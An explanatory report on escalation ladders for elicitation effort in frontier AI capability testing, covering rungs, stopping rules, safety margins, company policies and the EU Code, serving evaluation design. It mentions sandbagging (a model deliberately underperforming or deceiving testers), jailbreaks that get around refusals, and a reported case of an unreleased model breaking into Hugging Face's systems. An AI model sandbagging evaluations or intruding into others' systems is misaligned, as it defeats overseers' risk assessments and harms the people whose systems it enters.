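# Escalation ladders for elicitation effort in frontier model testing: rules fixed before the test begins

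## What an escalation ladder is and why its rules are fixed before testing

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test how much it could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The score depends on both the model and the help testers give it, including how they word the request, which tools they supply, and how long they let it work. An escalation ladder is a test plan that lists levels of help in order. It also sets, before the first run, which result sends the testers up a level, which result ends the test, and what they may then claim about the model.

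A case from 2024 shows how much a model's score can depend on the help it gets. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security exercises for language models. In some of them, the model must exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets over-long input spill into neighbouring memory, to make a small program print a score that it could never print in normal use. Meta's testers gave the model the full source code and asked for a single string in reply, with no written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and from results like this Meta concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then gave the same model a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and up to sixteen steps to use them. It scored 0.71 on a single attempt, and 1.00 with ten attempts and a program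 to check which of them had worked.

Glazunov and Brand also tried repeating Meta's prompt, which scored 0.02 when run once and 0.20 over twenty attempts. Every success in those twenty attempts received half marks for an input of roughly the right length. They expected the score to level off around 0.50 with further repetition.

The two researchers' work on GPT-4 Turbo was an example of *elicitation*, which is work testers do after training to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or extra compute. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, call tools and manage its context, which is the text available to it at any moment. Fine-tuning is a further, short round of training. Extra compute here mostly means letting the model read and write more text, measured in *tokens*, which are fragments of words. The *token budget* is the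 total number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score that more or better elicitation would have produced. In the Google experiment, the gap was at least 0.69 when single attempts are compared.

Suppose OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 0.50 on these exercises. That score would be a *capability threshold*, the measured level at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or restrictions. OpenAI would have released GPT-4 Turbo without the safeguards if it had tested the model with Meta's prompt, but would have had to add them if it had used Google's set-up.

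### Why testers measure the model with help

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, gave three reasons in 2024 for measuring a model's enhanced capability rather than its performance with a plain prompt, even though the plain prompt is closest to the product as sold. First, attackers may fine-tune the model for their own purposes if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a thief copies them, or an employee misuses them. Second, even if the weights are secure, many users will try many approaches on a widely deployed model, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling will achieve. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability, and testers who actively try to draw out that ability make this harder to do.

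Not all of these reasons apply to every model. The worry about modification is strongest for models with open weights. It is weak for a model that its developer guards well and sells only through an interface, where the argument depends on the ingenuity of users instead. The worry about gaming applies even without an attacker. The general term for such gaming is *sandbagging*, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by a model or by the organisation testing it.

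*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that equates the benefit of elicitation with that of five to twenty times more training compute. A developer that skips elicitation may therefore learn about a capability only after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the danger that someone discovers a new technique after a model is widely deployed, and the model turns out to lack the safeguards it needed.

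The same paper concedes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. A ladder is necessary because the work has no natural end, so somebody has to choose one. Not every test needs the maximum effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which ten governments and public bodies produced together, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities to a level relevant to the purpose of the test. A test of what a bored teenager could do with a chatbot can stop at a much lower level than a test of what a state intelligence service could do.

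### Rungs and their order

Each level of the ladder is a *rung*. For each rung, the plan must specify the methods testers may use, the staff time they may spend and the compute budget. The usual order is prompting, a scaffold, tools, fine-tuning, then larger compute. This order reflects cost and access more than the nature of models. Anyone can reword a prompt, but fine-tuning requires training data and either the weights or a special interface that an outside tester must request from the developer.

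The order is a convention, and a tester may have good reason to depart from it. Glazunov and Brand started with a bare prompt, then added a scaffold, tools and a longer run all at once. Changing the prompt can also still raise scores after testers leave the bottom rung. With all the tools and twenty attempts, Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 on the buffer-overflow exercises. Its score rose to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

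Compute is the hardest kind of effort to give a fixed place near the top of the ladder, because testers can raise it at any rung. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept one simple scaffold throughout their main experiment and let models spend between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising far beyond the usual stopping point. A graph of success rate against budget is a *capability curve*, and the stretch where extra compute adds almost nothing is its *plateau*. A tester who has seen only the rising part does not yet know how well the model can perform at that rung. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours, on less than 30 million tokens.

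Some tests start at the top of the ladder. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for tests that aim directly at best-case performance, with a person stepping in to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. This is practical for a handful of long tasks but impractical for hundreds. It also doesn't show how little help is enough, which starting from the bottom does. McFadyen and colleagues point out that performance on small budgets tells us about misuse by people with few resources, while performance on large budgets tells us what a well-funded group could do. If only the upper limit matters, starting at the top will often be quicker.

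### What can happen at a rung

Three outcomes are possible at each rung, and the plan has to say in numbers where one ends and the next begins.

If the score reaches the threshold and the testers confirm that it is genuine, testing can stop, because further elicitation would not undo that result. The developer must then put the safeguards in place.

At the other extreme, the score may be so far below the threshold that even the methods on the untried rungs would not close the gap. The testers may then stop and declare an *all-clear*, meaning they conclude with a stated level of confidence that the model is below the capability threshold. The *safety margin* is the gap they keep between the measured score and the threshold to allow for the elicitation they did not try. *Stopping rules* are the conditions that end testing, either at one rung or altogether.

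A score is inconclusive if it is below the threshold but within a set margin of it, or if it is measured too poorly to tell whether it is safely below. The testers must then move up a rung. The *escalation rule* is the condition that requires them to do so. With a threshold of 0.50 and a margin of 0.20, for example, the testers stop at a score of 0.62, move up a rung at 0.40, and clear the model at 0.25.

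The rule is reliable only if the margin is wide enough to cover what further elicitation could add. Under the rule just given, GPT-4 Turbo would have received an all-clear with a score of 0.05 on Meta's prompt, and the next set of tools would have raised that score to 0.71. Covering that jump takes a margin of 0.66, which is larger than the threshold itself. So at the bottom rung, on tasks like these, no score could have justified an all-clear, and the only sensible rule was to move up a rung whatever the score. The margin can shrink as the testers use up the rungs, since less is left untried, but they need evidence for each reduction.

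A higher rung does not always give a higher score. On CyberSecEval 2's harder memory-corruption exercises, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.28 in one attempt with a plain prompt and 0.26 with the full set of tools. The difference may be noise, though Glazunov and Brand also observed that weaker models struggle to chain many tool calls without a mistake. Either way, the score to compare with the threshold is the best one properly measured on any rung so far, not necessarily the latest.

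### The two errors

The rules are fixed before testing so that testers don't choose whether to go on after seeing each result. By then, even a competent tester knows which answer each choice will favour.

A tester who wants a low score can get one by stopping early. For example, if the first prompt gives 0.05, the release date is near, and a bug in the scaffold would take a week to fix, the tester can stop there and truthfully report that the model scored 0.05. Each decision looks reasonable on its own. An escalation rule written before the test requires the tester to increase the elicitation effort or explain in writing why not. METR saw a related danger in revising tests after a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer may then be under intense pressure to design the new test to produce the desired result.

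The opposite error, overstating what a model can do, arises when testers are free to try many set-ups and report the best. Suppose a model has a 0.40 probability of solving each of 50 tasks, whatever the prompt. If a tester runs twenty different prompts, the best run will on average score about 0.53, which is above a threshold of 0.50 through luck alone. Testers can guard against this by keeping *development tasks*, on which they may improve their elicitation as much as they like, separate from *held-out tasks*, which they use only for the scored run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failure to separate them among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks testers to record every setting they tried and discarded, so that an outsider can see how many there were.

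Taking the best of several attempts is sometimes reasonable. GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 came from ten attempts at each exercise, but a real attacker can also try ten times and see at once which attempt crashed the program. The definition of the rung should state the number of attempts. Flaws in the tasks, however, can inflate scores. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many programs in the memory-corruption exercises crashed on a trivially wrong character. After they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

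*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) claims that a provider's capability evaluation is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is true when the testers left out effort that would have raised the score, but not when they inflated the score by tuning on the test itself.

Medicine has long used rules fixed in advance. Drug trials are registered beforehand mainly to prevent false positives, because the sponsor normally wants a positive result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, likens the incentives of AI developers to those of drug makers, and the comparison is apt for ordinary benchmarks, where a high score sells the product. On a test for a dangerous capability, however, the convenient result is a low score, since a developer that stops there may release its model. Rules borrowed from medicine must therefore set a minimum that testers have to do before they may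 report a low score, as well as limit what they may do to obtain a high one. Developers can also have mixed motives, since a model's skill at finding software flaws is both a hazard and a selling point.

### How far anyone does this

No published test of a frontier model seems to have fixed a whole escalation ladder in advance, although several parts of one exist. There may be an exception among the many system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release.

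METR's 2024 example protocol separates development tasks from held-out tasks, specifies when testers may stop improving their set-up, and includes a safety margin. It calls for one good effort, not a series of levels with triggers between them, and METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under its own guidelines when it published them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls *preregistration*, lodging a dated test plan before any results exist, best practice, but its document does not cover how to interpret results. Carro and colleagues provide a procedure for preregistering any kind of AI test, and remark that earlier proposals gave few details. The software tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* automates one of the rules by continuing to run a test where the estimate is uncertain and stopping where it is precise or stable enough. This determines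 how often to repeat a run, but not when to move to a stronger form of elicitation.

AISI's practice, as described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, comes closest to a counterexample. AISI writes and approves its experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before it receives the model. The plan sets out the elicitation procedure but not the final prompts, set-up or settings. This division seems right, because testers can fix the methods, hours, budget and triggers beforehand but can only write good prompts once they have seen how the model fails. AISI has also piloted three tiers of testing. The first is a few days of automated tests, the second is one to two weeks of testing with manual elicitation tailored to the model, and the third is several weeks of expert probing, sometimes with studies involving human participants.

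These tiers resemble the rungs of a ladder, but AISI moves up when a result is concerning or surprising, whereas a ladder also moves up when a low result is uninformative. If the lightest tier had been as bare as Meta's prompt, a score of 0.05 would not have alarmed anyone, and the manual elicitation would never have begun. AISI described the tiers as work in progress and acknowledged this weakness. It said that how often the lighter tests produce false negatives, and so wrongly exempt a model from more intensive testing, is a "key open scientific question".

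## Deciding how much effort the ladder must reach

The top rung should give the model as much help as the people in the threat scenario could give it. A capability threshold usually describes those people already, so a developer can start from its own threshold and ask what they could do with the model in practice. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree and another for a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.

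### Matching the tester to the attacker

AISI compares attackers by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in the subject and their access to compute. An attacker needs expertise both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. Compute matters most for methods that use a lot of it, such as having several copies of the model work together.

An attacker may have subject expertise but little programming skill, or the reverse. A virologist who cannot program may ask excellent questions and spot wrong answers at once, but will use the model through a chat window. A programmer who knows no virology could build a scaffold and run it for a week without being able to tell which outputs would work in a laboratory. A ladder that only adds software and compute at each rung therefore misses the virologist. If both attackers are plausible, the plan needs two top rungs,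 one with expert questioning and little compute, and one with heavy automation and no expert. The model should count as having reached the threshold if it does so on either rung. If the two attackers might work together, a single rung has to include both kinds of help.

Some risks involve no attacker. For example, a developer may worry that a model will misbehave while doing the company's own research. The relevant help is then whatever the company gives the model, so testers should copy the strongest set-up in internal use, with the same tools, permissions and running time.

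### A novice using a public interface

If the threshold concerns a novice with a paid account, a top rung of a clumsy prompt and a short conversation would be too low.

The novice gets the product as sold, including its highest setting and any included tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter. The top rung should include all of these, even if the testers had planned to treat tools as an advanced method. Refusals should not lower the score either, because someone more skilled may find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and post it where the novice can copy it. For this reason, according to METR, Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed that jailbreaks were possible and called for tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. A developer that wants credit for its refusals and filters can test them separately, as safeguards.

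Good prompts spread the way jailbreaks do, so a novice can use them without being able to write them. Testers should therefore work hard on the prompts for this rung, and they can reasonably try any scaffold that a novice could download and run.

The novice has no expert to pick the best of fifty answers, so the testers shouldn't have one either. Repeated attempts count only where a novice could tell which one had worked. A novice can see immediately that an exploit has crashed a program, but a mistake in growing a pathogen may not show up until weeks later, after the materials are spent, and the novice may never learn which step was wrong. Fine-tuning belongs on this rung only if the developer sells it to the public, and the compute budget is whatever the novice's account allows.

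The resulting top rung has simple tooling and very good prompts. A developer might reach it with a week or two of staff time, though a convincing result may also need a study in which real novices try the tasks.

### A well-funded group holding the weights

A group that has stolen the weights, or downloaded published ones, faces no rate limits, no monitoring and no risk of losing its account. It can train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on its chosen task, build its own scaffold, and let the model run for weeks. It has experts who can sort good answers from bad, so it benefits from many attempts even when the task gives no feedback. The top rung for such a group must include fine-tuning, the best available scaffolds, a large compute budget and expert selection of answers.

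Time is the hardest of the group's resources to match. The developer's test ends after some weeks, while the group can keep working for years and adopt methods invented later. This matters most for published weights, because the developer can't recall them.

The group is also at a disadvantage because it has to find and run the hardware for a large model, whereas the developer's own engineers know how they trained it and have tools built for it. Meta says in its policy that it may consider an attacker's costs and access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories. A month of work by the developer's best engineers could therefore achieve considerably more than a month of work by the attackers.

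Still, no tester can reproduce a year of work by a state programme. Two of the policies that METR quotes deal with this by extrapolation, but the quoted clauses don't include a method for it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required researchers to have enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Microsoft says testers should extrapolate from the resources used for elicitation to those of the actors in its threat models.

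One way to judge how much more effort would add is to record the score at several levels of effort. If the best score on the development tasks is 0.20 after one week of elicitation, 0.28 after two and 0.30 after four, the gains are shrinking, and a few more months of the same kind of work might add only a little. If the four-week score were 0.42 instead, the score would still have been rising steadily when the testers stopped, and any extrapolation from a month to a year would be unreliable. Testers can include these intermediate scores in the plan with very little extra work. Even if the scores level off, this is evidence only about the kinds of methods the testers tried, and a new kind could still raise the score sharply.

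### What a month and two million dollars buy

In 2024, METR thought a small team should be able to complete one evaluation in about a month for less than $2 million. It also thought the model's compute budget for each attempt at a task should be at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task.

The limits on time and money are based on what a developer can bear, not on an attacker's budget. METR thought a month was a reasonable time to delay a release or a larger training run. Ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thought spending much more might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier companies.

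If an expert costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800, and under the rule on compute the model should have at least $1,600 of compute for each attempt. Forty such tasks, run five times each, would cost $320,000. A task that takes the expert 128 hours needs $25,600 per attempt, so running twenty of these five times each would cost $2.56 million and exceed the whole budget. METR's own suite had only one or two tasks of about that length, and METR let testers stop a hard run early when the model was obviously unlikely to succeed. Stopping early saves money on weak models, but it saves little as models improve at long tasks.

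METR gave two reasons for choosing twice the human cost rather than, say, twenty times. The first was that an autonomous system that costs far more than a person can't compete economically, which rules out some of the scenarios METR had in mind. The second was that agents at the time made little use of much larger budgets. The second reason is weaker now, because McFadyen and colleagues found in 2026 that scores on several benchmarks kept rising as budgets grew far beyond the usual size. The first doesn't apply to a group that wants to succeed once and doesn't mind the price. For tasks such as building a biological weapon, METR suggested roughly ten times the token budget, with the model free to divide it between parallel attempts, retries and one long effort. Combined with the basic rule, this comes to about twenty times the cost of human labour.

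To judge whether the month was enough, METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test. If a developer's team finds no large gains in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. It adds that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and that general progress with AI agents may later make the same gains easy. A plan for the well-funded group should therefore treat the month as a minimum and cover the remainder with a safety margin.

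### What developers have committed to

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and METR found a commitment on elicitation in seven of those policies. The table below compares these seven and includes both the current version of Anthropic's policy and the one METR quoted. For the other companies, it covers only the clauses METR collected, so newer versions or other parts of their policies may contain more.

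| Developer and version | Methods named | Attacker to match | Budget | Rule for doing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | In the thresholds only | None | None for elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, superseded) | Fine-tuning, scaffolds, expert prompts, removal of safety training | Realistic attackers, including thieves of the weights | None | Full assessment after a set increase in capability or six months of new methods |
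| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Highest settings, very few refusals, best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if weights will be released | The adversary in the threat model | None | None in the elicitation clause |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Scaffolds and "other augmentations" | None; aims at systems others will probably build | None | None in the elicitation clause |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, several agents together | Actors in the threat models | No figure; extrapolates to the attacker's resources | Possibly a light screen before a deeper test |
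| Meta | Tools and scaffolds in current use | A particular attacker | No figure; may consider the attacker's costs | None in the elicitation clause |
| G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi | Prompts, fine-tuning, tools | None | None | None in the elicitation clause |
| Amazon | None; promises "maximal capability evaluations" | None | None | New test before major updates |

Most of these companies name methods, and about half name an attacker. None gives a budget in hours, money or tokens, so an outsider has little to check. For example, OpenAI could work for a day or a year and still satisfy the words "best presently-available scaffolds".

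The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a 6× buffer between the model and the threshold. If the 1% referred to training compute, a $500 million training run would have required $5 million of elicitation, more than twice METR's limit. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of attackers and to estimate informally what further research would add. It explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science was too immature to predict the right buffer.

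Both points are fair, but the figures had been useful. In an October 2024 entry on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6× buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing before it replies. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Without the 6× figure, it would have had no specific shortfall to report, only a general impression that some tests were weak.

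The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a minimum, which was basic fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It also provided for a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. Anthropic had to carry out the comprehensive assessment if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to four times the *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. This was a two-rung ladder with a trigger fixed in advance, but the trigger depended on how much a model had changed since its last comprehensive assessment, not on how close it was to the threshold.

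The current version of Anthropic's policy has no clause on how hard testers must try. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that a model is dangerous, and to publish its evaluations in a report every three to six months. It says it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its testers may well be trying harder than they did in 2023, but nobody can confirm this by comparing their work with the policy.

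Microsoft and OpenAI may each have something like two rungs. Microsoft calls its main test a "deeper capability assessment", which suggests a lighter screen beforehand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI plans to run low-effort "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives". Either arrangement is an escalation ladder only if a particular result on the lighter test obliges the company to run the more demanding one, rather than leaving staff to decide each time.

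OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, such as sandbagging, for which the company is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. A tester cannot set a meaningful top rung in these areas while the attacker is still undefined.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and another, unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. A developer that can measure how much compute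 its monitoring uses could do the same for elicitation.

OpenAI's testing of Astra resembled an escalation ladder. The company first judged that the model might have reached the Critical level, and it paused a significant number of Astra-related workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It described the level by what Astra could do when given help, "with the right tools and access". An inconclusive result led to more testing, as an escalation rule requires. OpenAI's public account does not make clear whether the company had decided beforehand that an inconclusive result would require more testing, or how much it would require.

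OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. These steps govern how much access the model gets to the world rather than how much effort goes into elicitation. A model could pass every review on tests that all used the same modest level of elicitation.

### What the EU asks for, and what companies reported

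The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR, Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk that the test brings out less than the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The examples include more compute during the test, changed rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, the elicitation must also match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use.

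The requirement to match expected use can raise the top rung above the attacker's level. A developer might sell a coding agent that can work alone for eight hours with a terminal and a browser, while its only threat scenario is a novice with a chat window. That scenario alone would justify a fairly low top rung, but ordinary customers will run the agent for eight hours, so the test must allow it to run that long too. The top rung should be at least as high as expected use or the threat scenario requires, whichever is more demanding.

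"State of the art" is a harder standard to write into a plan because it changes. If a developer registers its methods in January and tests in June, a better public scaffold may have appeared by then. To account for this, the plan can set a date for testers to check for new methods and list the sources they will check. Neither the Code nor the companies' own policies set a budget or a rule for when to try harder.

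OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published test reports with Appendix 3.2. Three companies had reported their elicitation methods: Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max.

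The three companies that did report gave different kinds of detail. Anthropic rewrote prompts for its weapons tests after analysing failures, and used variants of the model without the usual refusals. In a cybersecurity benchmark, its scaffold reset the model's context and summarised earlier work automatically. OpenAI counted some security challenges as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. It also mentioned special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which tests used which.

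Google DeepMind gave the most figures on repetition, and such detail lets an outsider place a test on a ladder. It reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests and 50 retries in tests for deceptive behaviour. For machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, so the total running time was about 32 hours in both cases.

The comparison shows that companies' reports were only loosely connected to their commitments, though a company may have done work it didn't report, and these models have since been superseded. Meta had promised to account for the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use, but the institute found nothing about this for Llama 4. Even the three fuller reports list methods without giving the staff time spent on them, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's prompt-writers spent two days or two months.

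### The safety margin as a substitute for climbing

A developer that does not want to climb to the top rung can keep a larger distance from the threshold instead. The trade can be written as a sum. Let *s* be the best score that the testers have properly measured and *T* the threshold. The developer can give an all-clear if

*s* + *u* + *f* + *e* < *T*

where *u* is the most that untried methods within the attacker's reach could add, *f* is the most that methods invented before the next test could add, and *e* is the measurement error. The safety margin is *u* + *f* + *e*.

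Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and *f* and *e* are 0.05 each. If the testers have only tried prompts, and tools and fine-tuning might add 0.35, then *u* is 0.35 and they can clear the model only if it scores below 0.05. Once they have tried tools, *u* might fall to 0.15, which would raise the limit to 0.25. After fine-tuning, *u* might be 0.05, and the limit would be 0.35. Climbing the ladder doesn't reduce *f*, however, and *e* shrinks only with more runs or more tasks.

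The sum is crude. Methods can reinforce each other, so tools and fine-tuning together may add more than their separate gains combined. But choosing the worst case for all three terms at once is pessimistic. The main difficulty is finding a defensible value for *u*.

The best-known estimate, which AISI cites and which dates to work by Davidson and colleagues in 2023, equates the gain from elicitation with that from five to twenty times more training compute. To use this estimate, testers must convert compute into points on their own test by running it on several models of different sizes. Suppose the score rises by 0.08 each time effective compute doubles. Five times more compute is about 2.3 doublings, which adds 0.19 to the score. Twenty times more is about 4.3 doublings, which adds 0.35. With a threshold of 0.50, and before any allowance for error or future progress, the developer could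 clear a model that scored 0.30 if it accepted the lower estimate, but would need a score below 0.15 if it accepted the higher one.

Anthropic's old 6× buffer would have covered little more than the lower end of this range. Anthropic called it a "scaling buffer", so it presumably also had to allow for growth in the models, which would have left even less for elicitation.

Later evidence gives reason to distrust any single range. The tools that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much in Glazunov and Brand's tests did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro on harder exercises, and McFadyen and colleagues show that scores also depend on the token budget. An average over many methods and tasks can't predict the gain on a particular test. No newer figure of equal standing seems to have replaced the old range.

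In 2024, METR gave rough estimates of elicitation gaps and proposed a more direct approach: measure how its published score for autonomous ability rises with effective compute or elicitation effort, and adjust each model's result accordingly. The score is roughly the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. METR named one very conservative limit. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought that releasing it or scaling it up by a factor of four was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That limit was much easier to meet in 2024 than it is now.

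There are hardly any measurements of *f*, the allowance for future methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy used calendar time for its six-month trigger because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of new methods. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter one led teams to test often rather than well. AISI hopes that a well-elicited result could serve as a forecast, since a later model may need very little help to reach a score that today's model reaches with a great deal.

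A margin for future methods needs an expiry date. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the plan can state that the all-clear expires after six months, or sooner if a new method appears, and that the developer will then test again. If the weights are published, letting the all-clear expire has no effect because other people already have copies, so the margin has to cover every method that anyone may invent for as long as the model is worth using.

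### When weak elicitation is enough

Some developers may prefer to skip most of the ladder and rely on a wide margin, which can be sensible. A full evaluation on METR's terms takes a month and up to $2 million, and it would be wasteful to spend that on a small model that fails even easy tasks. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy required no further testing for a model that was not notably more capable than the last fully tested one.

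An exemption based on an older model's result is only as reliable as the earlier test. If the testers under-elicited the older model, they may wrongly clear the newer one too. This is a practical risk, since Anthropic's own review in 2024 found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The plan should apply an older model's result to a newer one only if the earlier test reached the top rung.

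Without an earlier result, the developer needs to know how far the model is from the threshold. The developer can't tell this from a near-zero score on a plain prompt, even if it is far below the threshold, as GPT-4 Turbo's result with Meta's prompt showed.

The developer can get round this by making the tasks easier. If the dangerous ability is breaking into a well-defended network without help, for example, the testers might use small, poorly defended networks and give the model a decent scaffold and ordinary tools. A model that fails on those will very probably fail on a well-defended network, and partial successes show how quickly its successors are approaching the dangerous ability. The developer has to set the threshold on the easy test low enough that models reach it well before the dangerous ability appears. It must also have the full test ready by then, or be prepared to wait while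 it builds one.

Basic methods take little effort, and leaving them out can cause large errors. The lowest rung at which a developer may declare an all-clear should therefore include written reasoning, working tools, a handful of retries and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Beyond that rung, testers can reasonably use a safety margin instead of testing at higher rungs, provided they have measured on similar models how much those rungs usually add. Without that measurement, the margin is a guess, and a developer under pressure to release will tend to set it too low.

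If the developer can justify neither concluding that the model is below the threshold nor adding another rung, it can treat the model as over the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below. METR offers testers a similar choice. When the uncertainty around a score still includes the threshold, they can run the tasks again or act as though the model had crossed it. A developer that treats the model as over the threshold pays for safeguards it may not need, but no longer has to prove what the model cannot do.

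## Moving from plain prompts to scaffolds and tools

Outside testers can work on the lower rungs of a ladder (prompts, scaffolds and tools) as well as the developer can. Much of the work is repetitive. Testers run tasks, read what the model did, fix failures that had trivial causes, and run the tasks again.

### The baseline and the pilot

Testers should first record a score with a plain prompt and the simplest scaffold that lets the model attempt the tasks. AISI's elicitation protocol, published in July 2025, calls for this baseline, a decision about the type of analysis, and a pilot study. Without a baseline, a team that reaches a score of 0.40 after two weeks of elicitation can't tell whether its work added 0.30 or 0.02. The team needs that figure to judge what two more weeks might add.

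Human scores on the same tasks also help testers interpret a model's score. AISI compares models with human experts or non-experts, depending on the threat, or with other leading models. For example, a model score of 0.10 may be concerning if novices with a search engine score 0.02.

The pilot is a small run that shows whether the test works at all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. Testers explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the scored run. With 50 tasks, that could mean 3 for exploring, 35 for tuning and 12 for the score.

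Twelve tasks are very few to base a safety claim on, since each one changes the score by about 0.08. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. In a dangerous-capability test, it would be reasonable to tune on 20 tasks and keep 27 for the scored run, because the safety claim depends on those 27.

The same guidance covers automatically graded tests in general but leaves problems specific to agents (models that act in steps using tools) to other documents.

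A pilot can also reveal that testers are not measuring the model they intended to test. Companies that host a model may run it in a compressed form or with the wrong settings, which can lower its scores without any error message. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare their first results with the developer's published ones and to investigate any large difference.

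### AISI's checklist

Researchers following AISI's checklist then detect and fix egregious failures, try all the prompt techniques that might help, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and prevent leakage from the test tasks. Starting with the egregious failures makes sense because a bug can hide the effects of the other steps.

The score alone rarely shows when faulty software caused a model to fail a task. AISI's main statistic in its pre-release tests is the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on many pieces of software, any of which may have bugs, and that a bug can make a task unsolvable. An attempt scores zero whether a server crashed or the model couldn't solve the task, so testers have to read the transcripts, the full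 records of what the model wrote and did, to tell which happened.

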